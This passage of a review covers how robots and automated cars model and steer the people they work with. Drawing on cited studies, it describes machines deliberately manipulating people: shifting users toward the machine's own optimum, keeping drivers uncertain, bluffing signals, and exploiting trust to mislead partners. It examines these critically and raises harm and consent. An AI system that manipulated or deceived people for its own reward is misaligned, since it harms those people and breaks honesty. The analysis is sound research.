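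They also derive a guarantee of how well the robot will do with new people, but it holds only if those people come from the same population as the training partners. The general bound they start from is loose when there are few training partners. With 40 partners and at 95 per cent confidence, it adds at least 0.26 to the measured cost, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two recent systems reduce the amount of experience that a robot needs. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers people towards situations where their next action will help reveal their goal. Pancakes and muffins both require batter, for example, so watching a cook mix it reveals little about which she is making. Suppose both are equally likely, and nine in ten people making pancakes would next reach for a pan, but only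 one in ten making muffins would. Seeing her reach for the pan then raises the probability that she is making pancakes from 50 to 90 per cent. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, the robot identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives did. However, it needs a list of possible goals and assumes that a person keeps the same one throughout, so it cannot follow how her goals change.

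Mun and colleagues need less data because they specify the structure of the driver's mind by hand. They object that most latent-strategy models assume people always adapt in the same way. Their program keeps 20 guesses about how the driver sees the car and, under each, 50 guesses about her current strategy. It updates these guesses from her driving and from what the car has shown her. If its estimate that she expects the car to yield is 0.8 and the car then merges assertively, the estimate falls by a quarter at each step, to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.34. Each step takes about 0.11 seconds to compute, which is fast enough for a real vehicle.

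The program estimated the opinions that 30 real drivers in a simulator had of the car, and its errors were small. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because nobody can observe a driver's true opinion, and the researchers calculated the opinions used for comparison afterwards with many of the same assumptions as the program. The program's predictions of where drivers would go are a fairer test, and they were nearly as accurate for real drivers as for simulated ones.

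### Choosing a model

| Model | Suitable task | Data needed | Likely result of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | A few rounds with a shared goal | A score table and one learning probability | A failure that teaches nothing |
| Trust | One session with both safe and risky steps | Trust ratings from a few hundred people | People rely on the robot too much or too little |
| Learned internal model | Minutes of continuous control | Recordings of at least a dozen beginners, and known physics | People learn something false |
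| Latent strategy | Hundreds of encounters, or good simulated partners | Thousands of encounters | Poor performance with unfamiliar people |

If the person only has to choose between two known ways of doing the job, the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model is simpler than any of these. Otherwise, a designer with little data should start near the top of the table, because anyone can read and dispute the best-response model's assumptions. A designer can't tell from a list of eight unlabelled numbers why the robot has misjudged someone.

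The length of the task determines whether teaching is worthwhile. A robot that will meet someone only twice may not have time to gain back what it loses by teaching them. In a very long task, the choice of model can matter less because people eventually find out what the robot can do. For this reason, the advantage of Nikolaidis and colleagues' model over the cruder one shrank as their simulated games got longer.

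A robot should not teach by failing or exaggerating where an error could injure someone. Both methods make early interactions worse in order to improve later ones, which is acceptable when handling a plastic bottle but not when driving a car. The designer should use speech, a display or a safe demonstration instead, and should limit what the robot may do regardless of what its model of the person predicts. Mun and colleagues set such a limit by excluding manoeuvres with too high a predicted risk before the planner considers how the rest would affect the driver.

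The motorway merge doesn't fit any of the four original models well. The commuter and the car don't share a score, and they will never have thousands of encounters. A trust model taken from the table task would also get the sign of trust's effect wrong. People at the table who trusted the robot left it alone, but a driver who trusts a car to brake is more likely to close the gap. The two-layer model that Mun and colleagues use is a better starting point because it makes the link between trust and behaviour explicit, so researchers can check it against what drivers do.

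## Predicting where two learners end up

Robots may keep learning while people get used to them. An automated car might update its estimate of a commuter every morning while she updates her estimate of the car, and a change in either one alters what works best for the other. Game theory can predict where such a pair will settle. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players competed for control and tried to save effort. The pairs mostly settled at Nash equilibria. People who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution instead.

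Chasnov and colleagues replaced one of the players with a learning program. They found that the program can lead the pair to quite different outcomes depending on how it learns, even when its goal stays the same.

### A game with two costs

Each participant moved a cursor left or right in a web browser, which set a number h between −1 and 1. The program chose a number m, which the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. The two costs were

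person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine: ½m² − hm + h²

The researchers chose the formulas so that the possible outcomes would be far enough apart to distinguish, and the formulas don't represent any real task. The person's cost function is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest at h = 0 and m = 0, but neither controls both numbers.

For a fixed h, the machine's cost changes with m at the rate m − h. This rate is zero when m = h, so the machine's best response is to match the person. For a fixed m, the person's cost changes with h at the rate h − m/3 + 2/15, so her best response is h = m/3 − 2/15.

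At the Nash point, each is giving the best response to the other. Substituting m = h into her best response gives h = h/3 − 2/15, so h and m are both −0.2.

At the human-led Stackelberg point, the person allows for the machine matching her. Replacing m with h in her cost gives

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is smallest at h = 0.2. Her cost there is 0.080, compared with 0.144 at the Nash point. The machine's cost is 0.020 at both, so in this game she gains by leading and the machine loses nothing.

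### Why a fast machine lets the person lead

In the first experiment, the machine moved towards the person's position 60 times a second:

new m = m + α(h − m)

Here α is the machine's speed of adaptation, whereas in the table task it stood for willingness to switch. At α = 1 the machine copied the person immediately, and at α = 0 it stayed at −0.2. Twenty people each played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds. They ended up near −0.2 when the machine stayed still and near 0.2 when it adapted fastest, as the theory predicts.

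The machine's speed affects the outcome because it changes what people see when they move the cursor. At α = 0.003, the machine takes almost four seconds to close half the gap. A person who moves sees the effect of her own move before the machine has reacted much, so she finds the best position for wherever the machine is. If m is 0, she goes to −0.13. The machine drifts to the same position, which makes −0.18 better for her, then −0.19, and so on down to −0.2. At α = 1, the machine has already matched her by the time she looks at the bar. The bar therefore shows her how well each position works when she leads, and she can find the Stackelberg point without knowing that the machine exists.

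This works only if people search by trying positions and watching the bar. If they chose their moves by assuming the machine would stay put, its speed wouldn't affect where the pair settled. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this. It repeated the speed experiment with 30 people in each of three versions, in which one or both players controlled two numbers, and found similar results. Another 30 people saw a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, showing the cost at nearby positions if the machine didn't move. Their play shifted back towards the Nash point.

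The grid misled people whenever the machine was about to respond, which could explain the shift. But the program recorded 24 samples a second with the grid and 60 without it. If the machine also updated at those rates, it adapted 2.5 times more slowly for people with the grid, and the slower adaptation alone would push play towards Nash.

In the version without the grid, the machine's cost was lowest at a middle speed, because its ideal point lay halfway between the Nash and Stackelberg points. A designer who tuned such a machine's speed purely for performance would also be choosing where people ended up, and in this case they would be worse off than with the fastest machine.

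### A machine that predicts the person's response

With another 20 people, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine follow the rule m = Lh, which multiplies the person's position, h, by a number, L. L started at 1, so the machine matched the person's position. The machine then ran two 20-second trials, one with the plain rule and one with a small constant added, and measured how far the person moved in response.

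At L = 1, the person should move back by 0.2 for every 1 the machine moves forward. The machine's best rule against this response is L = 1.17. But the new rule changes how the person responds, so the machine measured the response again, for ten rounds in all. In theory, L settles at about 1.35, where each side's prediction of the other's response is correct. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. By the last round, the machine's rule did not differ significantly from the predicted value, although people's positions fell somewhat short of the predicted positions (p = 0.02).

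At the predicted end point, the person's cost is 0.060, lower than at the Stackelberg point, while the machine's has more than doubled to 0.043. Modelling the person has made the machine worse off because it uses a static model, which treats her way of responding as fixed. In each round, the machine picks the best rule for that way of responding, and then her way of responding changes. It updates the model each time but never accounts for how its next rule will change her responses.

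### Steering without knowing what the person is after

In the third experiment, again with 20 new people, the machine adjusted L without trying to predict anyone's behavior. It tried two slightly different values of L, compared its cost in the two trials, and moved L in the direction that lowered the cost.

We can work out the first round from the formulas. At L = 1, the person settles at 0.2 and the machine's cost is 0.020. At L = 1.1, she should settle at about 0.23, which raises the machine's cost to 0.026. The machine therefore reduces L to about 0.88, using the paper's step size, and her best position becomes 0.16.

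The process stops at L = 5/11. Substituting m = Lh into the person's cost gives a constant, plus a multiple of h², plus the term (2/15 − 22L/75)h. At L = 5/11 the last term is zero, so any move away from h = 0 makes her bar grow. She therefore stays at h = 0, so m = 0 too, which is the machine's ideal point. Throughout the process, she responded as well as she could to what she saw. The machine needed only its own cost and the position of her cursor.

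The formulas give these costs for the four outcomes:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent expectations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Chasnov and colleagues describe the steering as being at the human's expense. That is true compared with the Stackelberg point, where the experiment began, because her cost rises by a fifth. But her cost is a third lower than at the Nash point, so whether the machine has harmed her depends on where she would otherwise have ended up.

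People clearly moved towards the machine's ideal point. It is less certain that they reached it. The paper reports no significant difference between their final positions and that point (p = 0.07), but the accompanying statistics fit a test on 10 cases, not 20. With 20 people and the same average and spread, the difference would have been significant. (These figures come from the 2023 preprint. A journal version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.)

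The steering seems robust within this kind of game. It also worked when the machine started from L = 0, when the researchers moved its ideal point to other places, and when they used cost functions with a different shape.

The same sort of probing can benefit the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave both players the same cost function but showed it only to the person. The machine first held still at its best guess and recorded where she moved. Then it tied its action to hers, so that moving the cursor also moved the machine, and measured which way she pulled it. In theory, once the machine has found her best position, each further round halves the error in its own position. In tests with 80 people on the simplest version and 20 on each of three others, the machine's estimates converged on her optimum.

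A machine can steer a user even if its designer gave it no model of her and collected no data on her preferences. It only has to vary its behaviour, give her time to respond, and keep whatever improves its score. A company that tries two versions of its merging software on the road and keeps the one that loses less time is doing much the same, even if nobody there has thought about changing how people drive. Someone judging such a robot should ask what score it is adjusted to improve and whether that score includes harm or inconvenience to other people.

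### From the cursor to the motorway

The researchers gave the participants one goal and a bar that measured it exactly. The commuter has no such bar, and she cares about being on time, about safety, and perhaps about not being pushed around. The weight she gives each may vary from day to day. She may also fail to find her best response. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* used a neural network to predict people's choices in games and found that how well people respond depends heavily on how complex the game is.

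She can, however, see the car, whereas the participants couldn't see what the machine did and so had little chance of working out that it was changing its rule between trials. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person who reasoned at the machine's level could reduce its advantage. They didn't see anyone do this, but the experiment gave people hardly any opportunity to. Someone who saw the pattern could accept worse results for a few trials to teach the machine a rule that suited them, as people carrying the table could by refusing twice.

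The time needed is another obstacle. Each 20-second trial gave the machine 1,200 readings and the person time to settle. If one trial corresponded to one morning's merge, ten rounds would take only 20 mornings, but a single merge gives a noisy reading of a driver who may still be changing. A fleet could average over thousands of drivers, but it would then be influencing drivers in general rather than a particular driver.

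More complicated actions also take longer to probe. When the person and the machine each controlled two numbers, Isa and colleagues' 2025 method needed five trials per round instead of two. With ten numbers each, testing every link between them separately would take 101 trials per round, or about 42 minutes at 25 seconds each.

The experiments also lasted only 10 to 14 minutes. In the speed experiment, the program randomly swapped left and right between trials so that people couldn't memorise the answer. This was sensible for finding out where people settle, but it prevented the kind of learning that might become a habit.

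### Devices worn on the body

Prostheses, exoskeletons and brain-computer interfaces may fit the theory better than cars do, because the person and the device are in constant contact and usually have the same task.

Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, tested a wrist exoskeleton with 30 people, who followed a moving target on a screen while the device carried a one-kilogram load. Unlike the machine in the cursor game, this robot does estimate the person's cost, in particular how much weight she gives to accuracy relative to effort. It then minimises

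tracking error + (1 − λ) × its own effort + λ × her effort

where the designer sets λ between 0 and 1. (The full formula squares the efforts and adds small constants.) The estimate behaved sensibly in a first test with ten people. It rose when the instructions told them to take part and fell when the instructions told them to be passive.

The other 20 people then tried four values of λ. As λ rose, they contributed less torque and the robot contributed more, but their position accuracy hardly changed. The ranking of people by how much they contributed stayed roughly the same while λ was below 1 but disappeared at λ = 1, when the robot took the lead and people became more passive and more alike.

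In rehabilitation, a patient who lets the robot do the work may lose the exercise she came for, and a therapist who looked only at tracking accuracy wouldn't notice. But doing less while a robot does more may be an immediate reaction rather than a lasting change. Hafs and colleagues included trials without assistance only in an experiment with λ fixed at 0.5, so they can't show whether people remain passive after full assistance. They also tested only young adults without known impairments, and warn that patients with spasticity after a stroke may behave differently.

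Samuel Burden, who worked on the cursor experiments, has since helped apply game theory to devices that people control with their muscles. In Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues' *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, 14 people steered a cursor by tensing their forearms. Electrodes picked up the muscle signals, and a program called a decoder turned them into movement and kept adjusting itself. The decoder's learning rate and its settings for limiting effort affected how well people did and how they appeared to use their muscles.

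Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that Burden sees a use in rehabilitation, where an interface could prompt muscle activity that people struggle to produce when told to. The funders include Meta Reality Labs Research, and Meta already has a wristband that reads muscle signals, so the same methods could reach consumers.

It is hard to tell from such data whether the user has changed. Madduri and colleagues fitted a straight-line relation between the user's muscle signals and the positions of the cursor and target, and refitted it as the decoder changed. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that a new decoder also changes the situations the user encounters. Suppose a user pushes in proportion to the cursor's error up to 2 centimetres, and no harder beyond that. With a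 poor decoder and errors of 4 centimetres, her push is half the error. With a better decoder and errors of 1 centimetre, it equals the error. She appears to have become twice as responsive, although she has followed the same rule throughout.

Waggoner's formal proof covers a narrower case, in which the user changes but the changes either cancel out in the fit or concern situations that didn't arise. If the user's rule were a straight line and the data were noise-free and varied enough, the fit would recover the rule whatever the decoder did. But few people are likely to respond in perfect proportion, so the objection matters in practice. It applies equally to an automated car whose software is updated while engineers are trying to measure how drivers adapt to it.

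Waggoner suggests, among other remedies, adding small random changes to the decoder and seeing how the user responds. The machine in the cursor game did something similar when it added a constant to its rule. A designer can also study the problem in simulation. In *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026), a simulated user who had already learned a set of hand gestures used more muscle effort and moved the wrist differently once a decoder had to recognise the gestures. A real user who did the same might tire sooner, and a test of the decoder's accuracy would not show this.

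Waggoner also recommends longer experiments in which researchers don't keep restarting the decoder. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a six-hour experiment with ten people in which the decoder and each person's brain signals adapted to each other, and accuracy rose by about 20 per cent. Freezing the decoder partway through would have shown how much of that improvement came from the people.

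## Keeping influence over dozens of encounters

The machine in the cursor game steered people without a model of them. It tried small changes and kept the ones that lowered its cost function. Sagheb and colleagues saw drivers give way less and less to a car whose model of people was fixed, so they built a model in which people change. This let the robot plan for how its actions today would affect the same person next week.

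### An update for each part of the state

The model describes an encounter by the physical state s, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles, the person's latent strategy z, and her long-term state φ. What she does depends on what she sees and on her current strategy:

her action = π(s, z)

Each part of the state then changes by its own rule:

- next s = f(s, robot's action, her action)
- next z = gₛ(s, robot's action, her action, z, φ)
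- next φ = gₗ(s, robot's action, her action, φ)

The function f describes ordinary physics, gₛ describes how she reacts, and gₗ describes how those reactions change with experience. In the invented example of thirty mornings on the motorway, φ is the commuter's probability of yielding, z is whether she yields on a given morning, and gₗ is the rule that each merge lowers φ by 0.05.

The robot can't see z or φ, so the planning problem is an MOMDP. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all remaining encounters, given its current belief about z and φ. That action may be a test, such as edging towards the commuter's lane to see whether she speeds up. Problems of this size can't be solved exactly, so Sagheb and colleagues used POMCPOW, a solver that simulates a sample of possible futures.

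The framework does not specify gₛ and gₗ, so the designer has to supply candidates or have the robot learn them. It therefore provides a general form for models of human change but does not predict how people will change. It also defines influence only by the robot's reward, so a policy can count as influencing the person whether they gain or lose by it.

### What the older methods leave out

Sagheb and colleagues show that two earlier families of methods are simplified versions of this MOMDP. To get the game-theoretic method, they drop φ and let z be the robot's own planned actions. The robot knows its plans, so nothing is hidden and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. The result is a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader, as in the 36-encounter study. The derivation also assumes, independently of φ, that she can see the robot's next moves before it makes them.

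The latent-strategy methods are a special case that keeps the person's strategy, z, but holds φ constant, so the person always changes strategy by the same rule. They also assume that the robot will know z and φ exactly at the next step. The robot therefore never acts just to learn them, and it acts on its best guess. Even Parekh and Losey's RILI, which can detect a new rule, doesn't plan for changes in φ that its own actions will cause.

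A designer can use these derivations to check what a simpler method ignores. Assuming φ is constant does little harm if the robot will meet each person only once or twice. The derivations can't show that this assumption caused the older methods to lose influence over people, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Simulated people who change

In one simulation, each driver met the car 100 times on a highway. The driver began by responding to the car's moves. If the car had merged in front of the driver in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver started to act first and left the car to respond. After a crash, the driver went back to responding. Compared with the game-theoretic car, the car that used the full method slowed these drivers more, collided less often and earned more reward (p < 0.001 for each).

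This test favoured the full method, because the car's φ distinguished the same two roles that the simulated drivers switched between. Real drivers are unlikely to fit a designer's categories as well. A car that learned the rule by which the simulated drivers switched roles could merge in every other encounter without ever provoking them, because it would merge only three times in six encounters.

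Another simulation compared the full method with RILI in three tasks: a chase around a circle, an overtaking task, and a task in which a robot arm and its partner each reached for one of three objects. Each of 50 simulated people had 100 encounters. The full method influenced them more often in all three tasks (p < 0.001), while RILI had to relearn their behaviour whenever their rule changed. In the reaching task, the robot earned its reward for choosing the same object as its partner, but the researchers counted a success only when the partner chose the object nearest the robot. A robot that correctly followed its partner to another object would therefore have earned its reward without being counted as successful.

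### A drone that keeps people guessing

Solving the MOMDP takes too long for many real robots, so Sagheb and colleagues also tested a shortcut on a flying drone. They set φ to be the person's belief about the drone's reward, and added a bonus for keeping her unsure of it:

total reward = sum of task rewards + λ × H(next φ)

The task reward was the drone's forward speed, minus 10 for a collision. H is the Shannon entropy of the person's belief, a measure of uncertainty, and the designer chooses the weight λ. If she gives probability p to the drone caring about collisions and 1 − p to it not caring, then

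H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when she has no idea (p = 0.5), 0.47 when she is 90 per cent sure, and 0 when she is certain. Suppose the drone can take a familiar action worth 5 points that leaves her 90 per cent sure, or an odd one worth 4 points that leaves her at 50 per cent. It will choose the odd action if λ is above about 1.9.

The drone therefore had to avoid hitting people while keeping them unsure whether it would. When Sagheb and colleagues first described the method in 2022, they acknowledged that robots may "mislead" people to keep their influence. They also considered adding random noise to the robot's actions, or rewarding it for visiting new states. In simulations with five kinds of driver, rewarding the robot for keeping drivers uncertain slowed every kind more than adding noise or using the unmodified game-theoretic method did. Two of the five imitated real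 drivers from the earlier study, one based on their first four encounters with the car and the other on their last four.

In the drone experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone flew across their path. Each person met both versions of the drone 25 times. The game-theoretic version always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. The other version switched at random between a longer and a shorter distance, so people couldn't tell how close they had to get before it backed off. This version spent significantly less time flying backwards (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), which the researchers took to mean that people yielded to it more.

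That conclusion has several problems. The 327 implies 328 pairs of measurements, but 11 people with 25 encounters each provide only 275, and the test should have counted people rather than encounters anyway. The measure also depends partly on the drone's rule, because a drone that waits until someone is very close may reverse less even if the person walks as before. A third version that always used the shorter distance would have shown whether the uncertainty mattered.

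The experiment also did not establish that the game-theoretic drone lost influence over time. The drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (the reported one-sided p was 0.09, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.18). The study therefore suggests that the unpredictable drone got its way more often, but it is weak evidence that unpredictability prevents a decline.

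In the 2025 version, Sagheb and colleagues present the drone's controller as a one-step-lookahead approximation of their MOMDP, but the controller adds a bonus for uncertainty that isn't in the MOMDP. A robot that solved the MOMDP itself would keep people guessing only when that improved its task reward, whereas this drone gets the bonus even when confusing people doesn't help with its task.

### Thirty trials with a car rewarded for slowing people

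Sagheb and colleagues then tested the full method with 20 people, who drove in a simulator alongside three versions of an automated car. One version used the game-theoretic method, another added random noise to that method, and the third planned with the MOMDP. After about five minutes of practice in each setting, everyone met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters per person.

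The MOMDP car held people back more than either of the others in both settings (p < 0.001). It also earned more reward. At the intersection it had fewer collisions than the other two, while on the highway it collided about as often as the noisy car.

Like the combined tests in the 36-encounter study, these tests count each person more than once, treating 20 people as 600 cases. In the example trajectories, the MOMDP car still crosses the intersection ahead of the driver at the end, while people have learned to get around the other two cars. This fits the claim that only the MOMDP car kept its influence, but the reported tests compare averages over all 30 trials, so they show only that it had more influence on average. A direct test would check whether the gap between the cars widened from the early trials to the late ones.

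Many of the "first" encounters with a car also involved people who had already encountered another one. Someone who met the MOMDP car last, for example, had already had 120 encounters with the other two. The researchers balanced the order of the cars across participants, so this shouldn't favour one car.

In ratings given after each car, participants found the MOMDP car harder to predict than the others and felt they had changed their own driving more because of it. The others included the noisy car, so small random variations in steering evidently don't have the same effect. A driver needs to know whether the car will merge, and she can often tell even if it wobbles.

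As in the earlier study, the car earned reward by slowing participants, who scored points for getting ahead, so the car succeeded when participants lost ground. Participants did benefit from having fewer collisions at the intersection. Sagheb and colleagues report the car's reward but not the participants' scores, so it is unclear whether safer crossings made up for the lost distance.

Sagheb and colleagues describe the result as more defensive driving, and give one example of the car's purpose as keeping drivers at a safe speed. But the reward contains no speed limit, so the car is rewarded for slowing even someone who is already driving slowly. In principle, its reward would be highest if the driver reversed. If the purpose is to discourage speeding, the designer should penalise the car only for the amount by which the driver exceeds the limit.

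### Bluffing with published odds

*Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* criticises deliberate unpredictability because it could be seen as "strategic dishonesty". It proposes that the car publicly commit to a rule for how often it will signal by nudging forward slightly at an intersection, and then signal at random according to that rule.

In the paper's example, the driver first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the car will go. Driving ahead without checking is worth 1 point to her if the car waits and −3 if it goes. Holding back until the way is clear is worth −1 if the car waits and 0 if it goes. At 20 per cent, driving ahead is worth 0.2 on average and holding back −0.8, so she drives ahead. She would be indifferent between the two at 40 per cent.

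The car nudges every time it intends to go and in about 22 per cent of the cases in which it intends to wait. In 1,000 crossings, that makes 200 real warnings and 175 bluffs. A driver who fully believed the published odds would see a nudge and put the chance of the car going at 53 per cent. The driver in the example gives the signal a weight of 0.6 and her earlier opinion a weight of 0.4, so her estimate is exactly 40 per cent. The researchers assume she then holds back, which means she drives cautiously in 37.5 per cent of crossings. If the car nudged only when it intended to go, she would do so in 20 per cent. If she gave the signal a weight below 0.25, no nudge could persuade her to hold back.

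It is debatable whether this is more honest, because nearly half the nudges are bluffs and publishing the odds helps only people who read them. Without reading them, the commuter would have to work out the odds from her own morning encounters with the car, as she would with any other unpredictable car.

In the simulation, a car that wrongly assumed the driver trusted it fully made its nudge slightly too small, then drove on as though she had agreed to wait. It collided in 20.3 per cent of crossings, compared with none when it had the correct trust level. A car that relies on persuasion should therefore still check that the other driver has slowed before it moves.

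### Weighing influence against trust

In July 2026, Mun and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier methods, published two objections to them: unpredictable behaviour makes people trust a robot less, and solving an MOMDP is too slow for real driving. Their controller, BAIT (Belief-Aware Influence and Trust), plans for influence and trust together.

The car uses a particle filter, which keeps the two layers of guesses described earlier. Each guess about φ, how far the driver expects the car to give way, drifts slowly from one step to the next. The guesses about z, how much weight she puts on getting ahead, change faster. Each moves halfway towards the strategy its φ predicts, with some random variation. The filter then gives more weight to the guesses about z that best explain her last few actions. To weight the guesses about φ, it also uses the gap between the vehicles and how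 quickly that gap is closing, because these are evidence of what the car has led her to expect.

The planner tries out 100 possible sequences of actions, each five steps long, and scores how each would affect her beliefs:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The designer sets β between 0 and 1. Both costs depend on φ and on its entropy H:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

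trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

Working these out for three drivers shows what each part of the planner aims for:

| What the driver expects | φ | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car will almost certainly push in | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| It could do either | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will almost certainly give way | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

With β = 1, the car tries to keep the driver unsure whether it will push in or give way. It ranks this doubt above even her near-certainty that it will push in. With β = 0, it tries to convince her that it will give way. The belief cost applies only when the vehicles are close enough to compete for the same space.

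BAIT also limits the task cost, which covers avoiding collisions and completing the merge. It effectively rules out any sequence whose average task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds 2.5. A plan can meet this constraint, which Mun and colleagues call strict, and still turn out badly. If the costs were normally distributed, a plan right at the limit would exceed 2.5 about one time in six. The limit also depends on the same model of the driver as the rest of the plan.

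The recommended version switches between the two aims instead of blending them. It sets β to 0, changes it to 1 if fewer than three of the last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and switches back when neither is true. In effect, the car is polite until people take advantage of it, and then becomes unpredictable for a while.

Thirty simulated drivers each met the car in 20 merges. They covered a total distance of 1,958 units against the car that was always in trust mode and 1,534 against the one always in influence mode, or 22 per cent less. Their distance against the switching car fell between the two and differed significantly from both. The car in influence mode did about as well as a game-theoretic car with an entropy bonus like the drone's.

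Mun and colleagues also tried a car that was predictably assertive. The simulated drivers covered 1,963 units against it, about the same as against the polite car. The researchers concluded that a car's influence depends on being unpredictable, whatever people expect it to do. But this result follows from how they programmed the simulated drivers, which became cautious when unsure and aggressive when they had been fairly sure for several steps, even if they were sure that the car would push in.

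Real people can respond differently. On the one-lane bridge, the car that retaliated became more effective as people learned exactly what it would do. Cooper and colleagues also found that 73 per cent of the people who met that car called their own driving fair, compared with 32 per cent of those who met the submissive car (p < 0.005). A robot may therefore be able to keep its influence by being open about how it will respond. A car on a public road, however, would need a milder response than blocking the way.

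### The test with people and vehicles

Thirty people then drove against three versions of BAIT in a simulator, with 20 merges each. They made significantly less progress against the switching car than against the one that was always in trust mode (p < 0.01). The difference between the switching car and the one always in influence mode was not significant (p = 0.811), although that doesn't prove that the two were equally effective. These were the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

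| Statement | Always trust mode | Switching | Always influence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I felt comfortable driving alongside it | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| It made me tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

People trusted the switching car significantly more than the car in influence mode (p = 0.0128, corrected threshold 0.0167). They found the switching car harder to anticipate than the car in trust mode, with medians of 4 and 6.

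Mun and colleagues left the earlier methods out of this study because the influence version of BAIT had matched one of them in simulation. The result therefore shows that people preferred one version of BAIT to another, but it isn't direct evidence that they would trust BAIT more than the drone's method or the full MOMDP. The results include the participants' progress and ratings but not how often they crashed or nearly crashed, which would matter more for a real car.

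The researchers installed the switching version on a Polaris GEM, a small electric vehicle, and had it merge in front of a similar vehicle with a human driver. It completed the merge in ten successive encounters, and the driver consistently gave way. A satellite receiver with a base station supplied more accurate positions than an ordinary car would have. The test had no comparison controller, so it can't show that a different controller would have lost its influence over the same ten merges.

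### What a trust rating can show

BAIT's higher trust rating is an improvement for participants, who would otherwise have driven beside a car they trusted even less. But its median of 3 is below the middle of the scale, so most participants did not agree that the switching car would behave safely. The polite car scored 5, and participants learned to take advantage of it. In a merge, trusting a car can mean being confident that it will brake, and BAIT's influence mode is designed to weaken that confidence. *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics (2021)* suggests asking how much people should trust social robots, as well as how to increase that trust.

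People may also trust a robot because they don't realise that it is steering them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Both want more plates on the table and would rather the other carried them. If the person already expects carrying to be easy for the robot, and allows that it may be trying to influence her, the robot brings two plates in each round. It scores 2.4 and she scores 4.

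When the robot brings only one plate in the first round, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself in the second. The robot then scores 2.8, a gain of 0.4 points, while she scores 2, a loss of 2 points, and there is one plate fewer on the table.

Losey, who later worked on both the MOMDP framework and BAIT, also tested this kind of behaviour on people. Ten volunteers balanced a pendulum on a screen with help from a virtual robot. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that people would take over. The volunteers did more of the work with the second version, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time.

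They also felt they understood the two robots about equally well, with average ratings of 5.05 for the misleading robot and 5.45 for the helpful one. But they were much less likely to think that the misleading robot wanted the pendulum upright (3.45 against 5.60), although it did. Asking people only whether they understood the robot would not have revealed this difference.

Misleading people doesn't always leave them worse off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot pulled a table away from its goal to get a person to push harder, and both did better on the simulation's measures. To find out whether steering harms people, researchers have to measure outcomes such as the commuter's delays and near misses.

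Even good results wouldn't settle whether a company may influence drivers who never agreed to it. But researchers could at least test whether people still trust the car once its behavior is explained. After the last merge, they could tell participants that the car gains when they yield and becomes unpredictable when they don't, then ask for the ratings again.

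## Deciding whether a habit shift is the robot's side effect

Drivers might keep trusting the merging car even after someone explains what it gains when they yield. Their continued trust wouldn't settle whether the car has changed their habits in a way that someone should be held responsible for.

One robot can cause several habit shifts, so anyone judging a case should take them one at a time. The commuter might learn to close the gap on the automated car and later start doing the same to her neighbours, and the verdicts on the two could differ. Six questions cover most of what matters:

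| Question | Evidence | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot cause the shift? | How similar people behave without the robot | Whether there is a case at all |
| Was the shift a means to the robot's goal or a by-product? | Whether the robot would act differently if people responded differently | Exploitation or side effect |
| Could anyone have foreseen it? | Earlier studies, trials and logs | Who is to blame |
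| Does it harm the person or others? | Delays, near misses, lost skills | How serious it is |
| Would the person approve if she knew about it? | Her answers before and after the change | Whether the robot may carry on |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Behaviour after the robot changes or leaves | Which remedy to choose |

The answers can't be added up into a score for how badly a shift needs a remedy. A shift that the robot exploits may need no remedy if it harms nobody and people approve of it, while a by-product that nobody foresaw may need fixing urgently.

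### Compared with what?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses what to compare a changed person with. The simplest choice is the person as she was before she met the system. But people change anyway, often for the better, and with this comparison we would blame the system for every change. The alternative is to estimate how she would have changed without the system.

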